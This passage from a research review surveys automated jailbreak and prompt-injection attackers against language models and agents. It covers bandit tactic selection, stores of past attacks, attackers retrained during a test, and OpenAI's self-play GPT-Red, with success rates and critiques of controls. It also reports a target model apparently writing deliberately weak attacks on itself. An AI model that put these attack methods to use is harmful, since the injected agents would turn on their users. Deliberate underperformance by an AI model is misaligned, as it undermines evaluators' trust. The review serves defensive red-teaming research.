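Guessing would be right half the time. Zhang and colleagues think success is harder to predict than refusal because judging whether an answer is harmful is more subjective.

The team left out pairs of prompts whose measured success rates differed by less than 0.2, which made the task easier. But when each rate is measured from 20 responses and is near 0.5, a gap of 0.2 is only 1.3 standard errors, so some of the remaining pairs probably had the wrong prompt marked as better. Even a perfect predictor would therefore have scored below 100%.

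To rank many prompts, the team gave each one a score s such that the probability that prompt i beats prompt j is close to σ(s_i − s_j). An attacker can use these scores to choose among new prompts without sending them to the target. But the predictor first needs many responses from that target, unlike attackers that gather data as they go.

These accuracies don't show how much of what the predictor learned was specific to the target. If some prompts are stronger on every model, a predictor that learned only their general strength, s(x), would also do well. A better test is to train one predictor on each target and compare how well they all predict results on the same target.

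### Modelling attack type, language and format

In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) used a statistical model to estimate how an attack's features affect its success. They gave four language models 363 attack scenarios in English and Mexican Spanish, both as text alone and as text with an image. Nine native speakers of each language rated every response in that language, giving 52,272 ratings. A rating above 1 on a five-point harm scale counted as a success.

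Their regression has roughly this form:

logit P(success) = A(model, format, language) + B(language, attack features) + prompt + rater

The attack features are the technique, the way the attack uses an image, and the type of harm. The prompt term is close to s(x) because it raises or lowers success on all four models together. The rater term accounts for differences in how strict the raters are.

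Role-play and similar techniques worked less well in Spanish than in English, and attacks that relied on images worked better. The ranking of the models also changed. In English, attacks succeeded about 50% of the time on Mistral's Pixtral Large and 31% on Alibaba's Qwen Omni. In Spanish, the rates were 32% and 36%. Different people rated the two languages, but the same people rated both models within each language, so a generally stricter Spanish panel wouldn't explain the reversal.

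An attacker can't use this regression to learn which technique suits which model, because its formula lets a technique's effect vary with the language but not with the model. The regression also estimates average effects in data already collected, so its results are not comparable to Zhang and colleagues' accuracy on new questions.

### Predicting a new model from a few tests

Several methods can use a few of a new model's responses to estimate the overall success rate of attacks against it. Helm and colleagues studied 79 models from many developers using 2,622 attack prompts. They gave every model the same small sample of prompts and converted its responses into vectors. Models that answered alike had similar vectors, so the team could predict the attack success rate for a new model from its position relative to the others.

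They then combined this prediction with the new model's own success rate on the sample:

estimate = α × (rate on the sample) + (1 − α) × (prediction from the map)

The best α rose from an average of 17% with one prompt, when the estimate depended mostly on the other models, to 84% with 50 prompts. The combination reduced the average error by about 5 percentage points with five prompts, but by only 0.3 points with 50, compared with using the sample rate alone.

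The map predicts a model's general robustness, r(m), better than its particular weaknesses. Using harmless prompts to place models on the map worked about as well as using a typical category of harmful prompts. Helm and colleagues conclude that the map captures a model's general behaviour, not its vulnerability to a particular category of attack.

Item response theory has a similar limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recovered the scores of several benchmarks from about ten items, choosing each item based on the model's earlier answers. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* similarly recovered model rankings on six benchmarks. But both methods favour items that separate generally safe models from generally unsafe ones. A prompt that breaks one safe model and fails on several unsafe ones would score badly, though a matched attack needs exactly that kind of prompt.

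*CollabEval* (2026) describes a method that comes closer to predicting a full profile. It builds a table of models' scores on prompts, then uses related models' results to predict a new model's scores on prompts it never received. It also corrects the predicted scores for bias. The method is for evaluating models in general, so it would be useful here only if it worked on jailbreaks.

We found no study that uses a few tests to predict how often each jailbreak prompt will succeed against a new model. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that this would be difficult for a newly pretrained model, because part of its profile depends on chance during training. Fifty prompts can identify a pretraining run only by matching it to a stored profile, which a new run doesn't have.

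### Combining results from different papers

Published success rates often aren't comparable, which limits their use as a ready source of data. Two papers could report very different rates for the same responses if their judges make different errors. With the error rates of Chang and colleagues' judge, a true success rate of 0.30 would appear as 0.55. With Mistral's rate of missed outcomes in APort Vault and almost no false alarms, it would appear as 0.19.

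The number of attempts allowed can change which attack ranks higher. Nguyen and colleagues first compared an attack that rewrites the request in rounds, using up to 25 responses, with a nested fictional story that got one response. On Vicuna, rewriting scored 32 percentage points higher. When both could use at most five responses, the story scored 50 points higher. The second comparison also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

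Repeated attempts can produce successes even without a jailbreak. Llama 2 refused all 50 plain requests when Nguyen and colleagues sent each one once. When they sent each request 100 times, the search for refusal phrases counted at least one response as a success for every request, and the language-model judge did so for half of them.

Rates from two papers are safest to combine when both teams used the same prompts, settings, number of attempts and judge. If the teams saved the models' responses, someone else can apply one judge to all of them. Chang and colleagues released their models and the judge's labels but not the responses, so anyone who wants to use a better judge must generate the responses again.

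### How profiles age

A profile describes one version of a model, and an update can change the profile without changing the average success rate. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) had tested an older model from each of the same four developers on the same 363 scenarios in English. The table compares their results with Ford and colleagues' English results.

| Older and newer model | Text only | Text with image | Average |
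|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.3% → 11.6% | 7.0% → 10.9% | 10.7% → 11.3% |
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 30.1% → 17.7% | 8.4% → 18.6% | 19.2% → 18.2% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 63.6% → 55.4% | 61.2% → 45.5% | 62.4% → 50.5% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 31.9% → 30.5% | 45.4% → 31.9% | 38.6% → 31.2% |

Ford and colleagues report a larger fall for Pixtral, from 62.4% to 41.2%, but the first figure is for English alone and the second averages English and Spanish. The newer rate in English is about 50.5%.

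OpenAI's average hardly changed, but text-only attacks became much less successful and attacks with images became more than twice as successful. A tester who measured only the average would have missed both changes. The two studies used different groups of raters, so small changes may not be real. But a stricter or more lenient group would probably have moved both rates in the same direction.

A service can also change its model without announcing it. To detect this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues propose re-estimating the model's general safety from 40 items and comparing the result with the earlier estimate. This can miss a replacement that is equally safe overall, so a further test compares the new responses with stored responses from the model that the service claims to run. Even an unchanged service can give different answers to the same item, so the team first measured how often this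 happens.

How much of an old profile stays accurate depends on the kind of update. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, changing the order of the post-training examples hardly affected the profile, but a new pretraining run lowered the correlation to 0.811, or to 0.779 if the pretraining data changed too. Users rarely know which kind of update a new version involves, but they can estimate how much the profile has changed by repeating a random sample of the old tests. With 200 prompts and 20 responses to each, a correlation near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.03. That takes 4,000 responses, about 6% of the number needed to remeasure the whole profile.

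## Attackers that adjust to one target during a test

Measuring a full vulnerability profile takes tens of thousands of responses from each model. An adaptive attacker instead starts with little or no data about its target and uses each response to decide what to send next. Depending on its design, it keeps what it learns in a rule for choosing among attacks, a record of past attempts, or the attacker model's own weights.

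A success rate that climbs during a test doesn't prove that the attacker has learned anything specific to the target model. Each of the other possible explanations can be tested with a control.

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The attacker made more attempts | The same attacker with learning switched off and the same number of queries |
| It found prompts that work on most models | The same attacker after learning on a different model |
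| It drifted towards easier requests | A fixed list of requests |
| It found answers that fool the judge | A second judge that it never learned from |

The first control is common in the studies below, and the second is rare.

### Exploring and exploiting

Suppose an attacker has 100 attempts against a target and can use tactic A or tactic B. A works 20% of the time and B 50%, but the attacker doesn't know these rates. Choosing at random gives 35 successes on average, and using B throughout would give 50.

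A simple plan is to try each tactic ten times and then stay with whichever did better, tossing a coin if they tie. An attacker who follows this plan picks B 92% of the time and averages about 45 successes.

An attacker that explores too little can settle on the weaker tactic. Suppose it tries each tactic once and from then on always uses the one with the higher success rate so far. There is a 10% chance that A succeeds and B fails on those first tries. The attacker will then never return to B, because A's success rate will stay above B's, which is zero, and it will finish with about 21 successes.

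Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) tested two common solutions. The ε-greedy rule usually picks the option with the best record but sometimes picks one at random (10% of the time in these tests). The upper confidence bound rule adds a bonus to each option's record and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the option gets more tries. A third solution, Thompson sampling, randomly draws a plausible success rate for each option and picks the option with the highest draw. An option with few tries has a wide range of plausible rates, so it sometimes gets the highest draw.

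### Choosing among millions of combinations

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies Thompson sampling to a public collection of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics. Pairing every request with every tactic gives 672 million combinations, far too many to test individually. The method therefore uses a contextual bandit, which predicts each combination's success from a description of it, so a result for one combination also changes the predictions for similar ones.

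In each trial, the program draws 500 random combinations of a request and a tactic and represents the meaning of each combination with 20 numbers. A small neural network estimates how likely each combination is to succeed and how uncertain that estimate is, and the program draws a score from the resulting range. An attacker model turns the highest-scoring combination into a prompt. The target answers, the judge gives a verdict, and the program adjusts the network's 2,201 weights to fit the verdict. The program never reuses a combination that worked, so it must find similar ones to keep succeeding.

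The control chose combinations at random. Both methods made 10,000 attempts on each target. The last column shows results for a bandit that learned on the other model in the table and then made 5,000 attempts without further learning.

| Target | Random choice | Bandit that explores more | Bandit that explores less | Explores less, learned on the other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% | 55.5% |
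| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% | 25.4% |

On a third target, Llama 3.3 70B, random choice succeeded 18.3% of the time and the bandit that explores less succeeded 55.8%. The number of attempts was the same, so more attempts can't explain these gains.

Much of the gain seems to come from choosing which requests to try. The bandit that explores less succeeded with requests that were more alike than those that succeeded under random choice, and on Llama 3 70B they were concentrated in medical and health topics. Its tactics stayed varied, with about 480 different ones in every 500 successes on Mistral. Zymet and colleagues suggest that the targets' safety training guards against certain kinds of request but not certain kinds of tactic. A red team with a fixed list of requests would therefore gain less from this method.

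The team also ran a test with 400 fixed requests, in which a trained bandit chose only the tactic and had up to 150 attempts per request. It broke 100% of the requests on Mistral and 93.4% on Llama 3 70B. But the test had no control that chose tactics at random, and even tactics that work only 2% of the time would break about 95% of requests within 150 independent attempts.

The last column of the table reports a test of whether the bandit learned about its target or about attacks in general. On Mistral, the bandit that had learned on Llama 3 kept 96% of the gain over random choice. On Llama 3, the bandit that had learned on Mistral kept 46%. These percentages probably overstate how much of the learning was general, because the transferred bandits had finished learning before the test began, while the others made their early attempts with little data. In a separate run on Mistral, the success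 rate reached about 78% by the end.

A bandit run against only one target can't separate a prompt's general strength, s(x), from the interaction i(m, x), because its results measure only their combined effect on that target.

### What a bandit's choices reveal

Ziakas and colleagues used a bandit to choose among ten styles of attack, such as slang or historical scenarios. They also trained a small adapter (a set of additional weights) for each style, so that the attacker model wrote better prompts in it. Against Llama 3.1 8B, these were the success rates with one prompt per request:

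| Attacker | Random style | Style chosen by the bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Without trained adapters | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| With trained adapters | 55.8% | 58.7% |

The bandit raised the untrained attacker's success rate by 12 percentage points but the trained attacker's by only 3. The test set probably had 104 requests, so the smaller gain is about three requests. The judge was also limited to searching for refusal phrases.

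The team looked at which styles the bandit used most on four models, and the two bandit rules had different favourites on three of them. This weakens the team's suggestion that the favourites reveal a model's weaknesses. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, the upper confidence bound rule used historical scenarios most often (35% of the time), while the ε-greedy rule used uncommon dialects 71% of the time. The ε-greedy rule may have settled on a style that happened to work early, like the attacker that never returned to tactic B. To measure a model's weaknesses, a tester should try every style the same number of times.

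### A store of past attempts

JailExpert, which Wang, Jian and colleagues (2025) describe in *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants*, keeps records of its attempts, whereas a bandit keeps only its estimates. Each JailExpert record contains the original request, the finished prompt, the template and rewriting steps that produced it, and counts of successes and failures.

The program organises the store by converting each request and its finished prompt into vectors and subtracting one from the other. The difference roughly represents what the attack added, and the program groups records with similar differences. For a new request, it builds one prompt from each group's most typical and successful method and starts with the prompts that best fit their group's usual pattern. If a prompt fails, it tries a similar past success from the same group. It updates the counts as it goes.

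JailExpert averaged a 90% success rate on 110 requests against seven older models, compared with 73% for the best rival method. In this main test, however, its store already held between 163 and 328 successful attacks on each target, which Wang and colleagues had collected by running four published attacks.

They then removed all data about the target and filled the store with attacks that had worked on another model.

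| Target | Data from the target | Data from Llama 2 7B | Data from GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 91% | 94% | 99% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The average success rate was 95% with borrowed data and 96% with the target's own data. Most of the store's value therefore seems to come from prompts that work on many models. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models share weaknesses because they have similar architectures or safety training.

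With success rates this close to 100%, the number of queries is a more sensitive measure. The published efficiency figures imply that JailExpert needed about three queries per request on GPT-3.5 Turbo with data from that model and about four with data from other models. On Gemini, it needed about 2.0 with Gemini's own data, 2.5 with data from Llama 2 and 1.3 with data from GPT-4 Turbo. Data about the target didn't consistently reduce the number of queries either.

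JailExpert kept updating its counts during these tests, so it could still learn about the target. Freezing the borrowed store would show how much the updates helped. In a related test with the target's own data, switching off the updates made a noticeable difference only when the program had few queries.

The store's main benefit may be that it reduces the number of queries needed to combine several attacks. Against Llama 2 7B, the four original attacks succeeded on 36%, 43%, 54% and 71% of the requests. If their failures were independent, at least one would succeed on 95% of the requests, close to JailExpert's 97%. The same calculation for GPT-4 Turbo gives 97%, and JailExpert reached 96%. The true combined rates are probably lower, because attacks tend to fail on the same hard requests. Running all four would also take hundreds of queries per request, while JailExpert needed about three.

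When Wang and colleagues gave JailExpert records from only one of the four attacks, it did better than the original attack in six of 12 comparisons, worse in four and the same in two, though it almost always used queries more efficiently. These mixed results also suggest that JailExpert's high success rate depends on having several attacks to draw on.

### A store in the form of a written guide

An attacker can also store what it learns as written advice. *RedEvoAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave an attacker agent seven attack tools and first measured how well each one worked alone on 80 cases against the target. A language model then used these measurements and records of the agent's own attacks to write a guide on which tools to use and when. Revisions to the guide were kept only if they raised the success rate on separate validation cases.

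One target was the model MiniMax-M2.5 running in Claude Code, a program that lets a model act on a computer. The attacking agent succeeded 77.5% of the time without a guide, 78.3% with a general guide written by people and 93.2% with the learned guide. It also used fewer tools per case with the learned guide (1.8 instead of 3.0), so the higher success rate didn't come from attacking more during the test. These figures leave out the attempts needed to write the guide, which include 560 attacks just to measure the tools.

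Without the measurements, the learned guide gave a success rate of 76.9%, no better than having no guide. But one tool, which scrambles the text of the request, reached 91.8% on its own. The guide may have helped mainly by recommending that tool.

Measurements on DeepSeek-V4-Flash would have led to the same recommendation as those on MiniMax, because the same tool did best on both models when each tool was tested alone. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that the guide still helped with a different attacker model or with different software around the target, but they didn't try it on a different target model.

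A technique can also look strong in the store only because it was tried on easy subjects. *JailbreakSkill* (2026) describes a program that reduces this problem by recording each technique's results separately for each category of harm, then ranking techniques within the category of the current request.

### Changing the attacker's weights

In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) retrain the attacker while it attacks. For each harmful request, the attacker model writes eight prompts, the target answers them, and a program scores the answers. The program then adjusts a small adapter so that the attacker is more likely to write prompts like the best ones. After 15 rounds, or 120 prompts, it resets the adapter and moves on to the next request.

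All eight prompts often fail on a hard request, so a verdict of only success or failure would give the attacker nothing to learn from. The score therefore also credits partial progress. It combines a classifier's confidence that the answer fulfils the request, a rating of how convincing and specific the answer is, and a small bonus for engaging with the request.

The program turns the scores into training weights:

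w_i = exp(β r_i) / Σ_j exp(β r_j)

A_i = w_i − 1/n

Here r_i is the score of prompt i and n is the number of prompts. A positive A_i makes similar prompts more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The parameter β rises from 1/3 in the first round to 5 in the last.

Suppose three prompts score 2, 1 and 0. Their training weights are +0.33, −0.09 and −0.24 in the third round, when β = 1, and +0.66, −0.33 and −0.33 in the last round. In both rounds, training reinforces only the best prompt. A more common method subtracts the average score from each prompt's score, which would give the middle prompt a weight of zero. Hu and colleagues favour the best prompt because one successful prompt is enough to make the target comply with a request.

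The control used the same attacker and the same 120 prompts per request but never changed the weights. The team ran both on 200 requests, with three kinds of attacker against each of four targets.

| Target | Fixed attacker | Attacker that learns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70.2% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.2% | 63.7% |
| Average | 55.9% | 72.4% |

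The attacker that learns did better in all 12 pairings, by 9 to 23 points. On Llama 3 8B, the simplest fixed attacker would have needed about 17 times as many prompts to do as well. This is strong evidence that the gain on that model doesn't come from more attempts. But the attacker that learns sent each target about twice as many queries in total, because the program has the target model grade each of its own answers. Hu and colleagues don't count these grading queries in the 120.

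Two older methods that put the target's earlier answers into the attacker's prompt, without changing any weights, averaged about 14% and 15% with the same number of prompts, far below the fixed attacker that kept trying. Access to feedback is therefore not enough, at least for an attacker this small (7 billion weights).

Part of the gain depends on the judge. The classifier that helped train the attacker also decided whether its attacks had succeeded. When a different model judged the simplest attacker's results, the average gain over the fixed attacker fell from 19 points to 9, and to 7.5 under stricter instructions. On GPT-OSS-20B, the success rate of the attacker that learns fell from 47.5% to 7.5%. It still did better than the fixed attacker on all four targets.

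Part of the gain may also have come from the attacker learning to stop refusing, which would help against any target. The attacker was an ordinary chat model with its own safety training, and it began by refusing to write the attack in both of the cases that the team describes in detail. This can't explain all of the gain, because an attacker that other researchers had already trained to write jailbreaks still improved by 12.5 to 23 points. Attackers trained beforehand on several models can also adjust during a test. The one that Wallace and colleagues built can use what it learns from one attempt in the next.

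Hu and colleagues' closest test of target-specific learning was to replay the final prompts on other models. On Llama 3 8B, learning had raised the simplest attacker's success rate by 13 points, according to the classifier alone. The same prompts beat the fixed attacker's prompts by 4.5 points on GPT-4.1 mini and did no better than them on GPT-OSS-20B. Much of the gain therefore seems specific to Llama, although each prompt also came from a search on Llama and may have overfitted to it. A better test would use the trained adapter to write new prompts against a second model and compare the results with those of an adapter trained on that model.

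The method is also sensitive to its settings. With the simplest attacker on Llama 3 8B, it reached 66%, compared with 49% for the fixed attacker. Changing a single component usually lowered this to between 46% and 56%. A version that used 40 prompts in each of three rounds learned from the same total number of prompts but reached only 46%, slightly worse than the fixed attacker.

### Diagnosing a failure and proposing the next attack

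Attackers that refine a prompt over several attempts have to work out why the last attempt failed and then write a better one. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) tested whether each job should go to the session that had just resisted the attack, with its full history, or to a separate session. In each comparison, the same model served as target, critic and attacker, so only the session differed.

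| Who diagnoses the failure | Who writes the next attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 57.3% |
| Target's own session | Separate session | 63.2% |
| Target's own session | Target's own session | 46.2% |

The targets were agents doing simulated office, telecom, customer-service and coding work. A program checked whether the harmful action had taken place, so the differences can't be due to a lenient language-model judge.

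The target's session gives better diagnoses because it contains more information, including the reasoning behind the target's decisions. When the team removed that reasoning, the success rate of later attacks fell by 6 to 17 percentage points (for example, from 42% to 25% for direct attacks on Claude Opus 4.7). Outside attackers usually can't see a model's full reasoning or question it about a failed attack, so this method is mainly useful to a red team with access to the system.

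The target is poor at attacking itself partly because it often refuses to try. Refusals rose from 13.9% of tasks to 47.8% when the target's session also had to write the next attack. But GPT-5.1 in one agent framework refused only 3.6% of the time, and its success rate on direct attacks still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues think the model may have deliberately written weak attacks, though they note that its behaviour alone can't establish a motive.

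The second half of the paper's title is less accurate for GPT-5.5, a newer model. Combining the target's diagnosis with a separate attacker again worked best in all four tests. But letting the target do both jobs was only 2 to 11 points worse, and in three of the four tests it worked better than using separate sessions for both.

Kang and colleagues don't report how many attempts each attacker had, how many tasks there were or whether they repeated the runs. If all the attackers had the same limit, extra attempts can't explain the differences between them. Some of the detailed results are also unreliable. Across the four kinds of work, the largest average gain from the target's own diagnosis was 22.3 points, for direct attacks on office workflows. But the published breakdown for those attacks repeats the telecom figures, where the reported gain was only 2.4 points.

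A good diagnosis could identify an obstacle in the task that would stop the attack on any model, rather than a weakness specific to the target. To test this, researchers could give the attacker a diagnosis from a different model that failed at the same task. If that helped just as much, the attacker would be learning about the task and not the target.

An experiment in *SIR* (2026), a paper on agents that operate computers, suggests that lessons from attacking one model can apply to others. An attacker drew principles from failed attacks on one model, then used them unchanged on two models it had not attacked before. The principles raised the success rate on both. One principle, drawn only from failures against Claude Opus 4.6, also helped against a model from outside the Claude family.

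## Attackers trained against many models

An attacker can also do most of its learning before a test begins. Its developer trains it on many attempts against one or more models, then uses it on new models. The choice of training models matters a lot because an attacker trained against a single model tends to specialize in that model.

### What the reward teaches

Most of these attackers are trained with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a loop much like the one Hu and colleagues ran during a test, with rounds of attacks, scores and adjustments to the attacker's weights. But in the 2026 paper's loop, each round covers a set of goals, such as getting the target to reveal its hidden instructions, and the program doesn't reset the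 attacker after each request.

In a common version of this method, the training weight of each attack depends on how it did compared with the others in its group:

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

Here r_i is the reward for attack i, and r̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and one attack in a group of ten succeeds. Then r̄ is 0.1 and σ is 0.3, so the success gets a weight of +3 and each failure gets −0.33.

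In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) used this method on Qwen3 8B, an ordinary chat model. The reward was 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one, and −0.2 for output with no readable attack. Training raised their best attacker's success rate from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal used in training, but only from 21% to 29% on new kinds. The two gains aren't strictly comparable, because success was judged by a language model on the old goals and by fixed rules on the new ones. Training also made the successful attacks slightly less varied.

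Training an attacker on one target makes it narrow because the reward doesn't depend on whether its attacks work on other models. Suppose one style of attack works 50% of the time on every model, and another works 70% of the time on the training target but 5% of the time on other models. Training on that target alone favours the second style. If the attacker trains equally on that target and eight other models, the second style averages only about 12%, so training favours the first.

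### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, the attacker that OpenAI announced in July 2026, trained against a varied group of models. Its main task is indirect prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues let it change one tool result, or a few unimportant files, while a defender model works on a user's task. GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the text it may replace, and it can test drafts on the defender a limited number of times. After a test, it sometimes receives everything the defender wrote and did, and often the probability of each piece of the defender's text. An outside attacker would rarely have that much information.

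The team trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which attacker and defenders learn at the same time. In each round, a program picks a task, a defender, a goal and a place for the attack. GPT-Red tests drafts of the attack and submits a final version. If that version breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach, GPT-Red gets no reward. Otherwise the defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red gets a reward if the defender carries out the attacker's goal, and the defender gets one for resisting and finishing the user's task.

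A defender that learns to resist one kind of attack forces the attacker to find another. Wallace and colleagues report, without giving figures, that when they trained attackers but not the defender, the attackers did well mainly against that defender and were more likely to settle on a single strategy.

They also ran a smaller self-play experiment with one attacker and one defender, and saved copies of both during training. Later attackers were better at breaking nearly all the saved defenders, including early ones, so training hadn't erased the attacker's older methods. But all those defenders were versions of the same model, so the result is weak evidence about other models.

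Self-play against one defender still often produced an attacker with a narrow range of attacks. The team therefore added many defenders, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack. This variety can prevent any one easy attack from working on all of them. Suppose each of nine defenders is vulnerable to a different style of attack, which succeeds 70% of the time, while every other style succeeds 5% of the time. An attacker that always uses the same style averages about 12%, while one that first finds out which style works on each defender can approach 70%. If some style worked 50% of the time on all nine, the attacker would gain much less from finding out each defender's weakness.

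The final GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and trained against GPT-5.5 and earlier OpenAI models. This training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and used its attacks to make GPT-5.6 more robust.

### How well GPT-Red works in new settings

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on an internal copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, whose scenarios it had not trained on. It broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people. The 13% is probably an average over human attacks, not the share of scenarios that at least one person broke, since people in the original contest broke even the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, in 13 of 37 scenarios. The figures compare GPT-Red's finished attacks with typical human ones, and don't show that it found weaknesses that all the competitors had missed.

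Part of the lead came from testing drafts. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write an attack without testing it, and much better when it could query the defender. GPT-Red did even better, so its training also helped.

In another test, GPT-Red attacked an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It first tried its attacks on a simulation, then used them on the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50. The attacks transferred in this case, but the simulation closely resembled the real agent.

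### The nine frozen defenders

An early training run gives more direct evidence that the attacks fit particular models. Wallace and colleagues trained one attacker against nine defenders with fixed weights. At the end of training, they tried the attacks it had found against each defender on the other eight. Attacks that had succeeded on one model did not always work well on the others.

The same attacker wrote all the attacks, and the defenders never changed. If the attacker had learned one strong universal style, its attacks should have worked about equally well on any of the nine models with similar robustness. Wallace and colleagues conclude that it had learned to inspect each defender's behaviour and tailor its attacks accordingly.

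In a published example of such an inspection, the defender had to sort messages by the car brand they mentioned, and GPT-Red had to make it choose the wrong brand. GPT-Red wrote a program that sent five versions of an attack to the defender, five times each. Four versions worked every time and the other worked once. GPT-Red had in effect measured a very small vulnerability profile, and it submitted one of the four versions that always worked.

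The nine-defender experiment doesn't show how much of the specialisation comes from skilful probing, because simple trial and error would produce a similar pattern. Suppose every prompt has a 20% chance of working on each defender, independently of the others, and always gives the same result when repeated. An attacker that has learned nothing about how to read a model's responses can try 20 random prompts and have a 99% chance of finding at least one that works. If it submits that prompt, the attack will succeed on the model it tested but have only a 20% chance of working on each of the others.

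As in the contest replays, some failures could also reflect differences in general robustness. To rule this out, we would have to compare attacks found on different models against the same defender. If the attacks found on each of two models succeed on that model but fail on the other, robustness alone can't explain the failures.

The experiment lacked two controls. The most useful would be to run the trained attacker without queries, or to secretly give it responses from a different defender. If its final attacks became much less successful with the wrong model's responses, it would have to be using information specific to the target. The other control, testing the attacker on a tenth defender kept out of training, would show whether this ability extends to unfamiliar models.

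Many of GPT-Red's attacks do transfer in one direction. In a separate test, the team took attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them on GPT models that GPT-Red had not trained against. The attacks worked more often on the earlier GPT-5 models, up to nearly twice as often. This resembles the contest results, where attacks that broke robust models also tended to work on weaker ones.

### When every attempt fails

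Reinforcement learning can't start if the attacker never succeeds. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Climbing the Hill* when they trained a small attacker, Qwen3 4B, against recent OpenAI models. They tested it on 560 cases in which an agent reads a hidden instruction while shopping, working on the code-sharing site GitHub or doing everyday tasks. They used only the GitHub cases for training.

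If all ten attacks in a group fail, there is no success for training to reinforce, and if all ten succeed, none stands out from the others. If each attack succeeds independently with probability s, the chance that a group of K attacks contains both a success and a failure is:

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

With K = 10, this chance is 99.8% when s is 50%, 18% when s is 2%, 1% when s is 0.1%, and zero when s is zero.

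Yin and colleagues therefore trained the attacker on a sequence of increasingly robust models. Before each stage, they checked that the current attacker succeeded at least occasionally on the next model. They changed only the target, keeping the same tasks and training method. The table shows the share of test cases in which the attacker succeeded within ten attempts.

| Training sequence | Success on GPT-5.6 Luna | Success on GPT-5.6 Terra |
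|---|---|---|
| The tested model only | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini, then Luna | 1.4% | – |
| GPT-5 nano, then Luna | 87.5% | – |
| GPT-5 nano, then Terra | – | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 nano, then Luna, then Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

Starting with an easy model is not enough, since learning to break GPT-4o mini barely helped the attacker against Luna. One published test case suggests why. The attacker trained on GPT-4o mini wrote blunt commands that contradicted the user's request, which robust models learn to reject. The attacker trained on GPT-5 nano wrote text that seemed compatible with the request, and the later stages refined this approach.

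The step from Luna to Terra shows that the attacker needs only a few successes against a new model to start learning from it. After training on GPT-5 nano alone, the attacker failed against Terra in all 1,800 attempts, ten on each of 180 tasks. After further training on Luna, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts. Those successes came from only about 11 of the 180 tasks, but training on Terra still worked.

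The three-stage sequence also involved more training than the two-stage one, so some of the gain on Terra could come from the extra training. This is less of a problem for the comparison between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano because both sequences had two stages.

Test cases also varied widely in difficulty. A single attempt on Terra succeeded 18.3% of the time. If every case had been equally difficult, ten independent attempts would have broken about 87% of them, rather than 45.0%. The attacker was therefore fairly reliable on some cases and almost always failed on others.

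### Reusing the attacker on new models

Yin and colleagues then tried the attacker from the last stage on models it had never trained against.

| Target | Success with one attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra (last training target) | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B with added injection defence | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
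| Muse Spark 1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9% | 7.3% |

Before training, the same attacker broke 0.2% of cases on Muse Spark within ten attempts and none on the five other models outside the GPT-5.6 family. Almost all of its success on these six models therefore comes from its training against three OpenAI models.

The attacker received the user's task, its own goal and the place where its text would appear, but no responses from the target. Its instructions were the same for every model. It therefore couldn't adjust its attacks to GPT-6 Luna or Gemini, and it succeeded against them with a style of attack that works on many models. In the vulnerability profile, training raised s(x), the general strength of the attacker's prompts.

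That style still worked better on some pairings of model and task than on others. Within ten attempts, the attacker broke 80.0% of the GitHub cases on GPT-6 Luna and 58.3% on Terra. The order reversed on the shopping cases, where it broke 15.0% on GPT-6 Luna and 31.7% on Terra. A difference in general robustness between the two models can't explain the reversal.

A trained attacker is also a good starting point for more training. After another stage of training against Muse Spark 1.2, the attacker's success rate on that model within ten attempts rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. On the newer Muse Spark 1.3, which it had not trained against, the rate rose from 22.0% to 73.9%. Most of the improvement carried over to the newer version, even though Meta had reported that this version was better at resisting prompt injection.

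This could mean that the attacker learned weaknesses shared by the two Muse models, or that more practice made its attacks stronger in general. Testing it again on GPT-6 Luna and Gemini would help show which explanation is right. If the gains there were small, the extra stage would have taught it mostly about Muse.

### One training target or several

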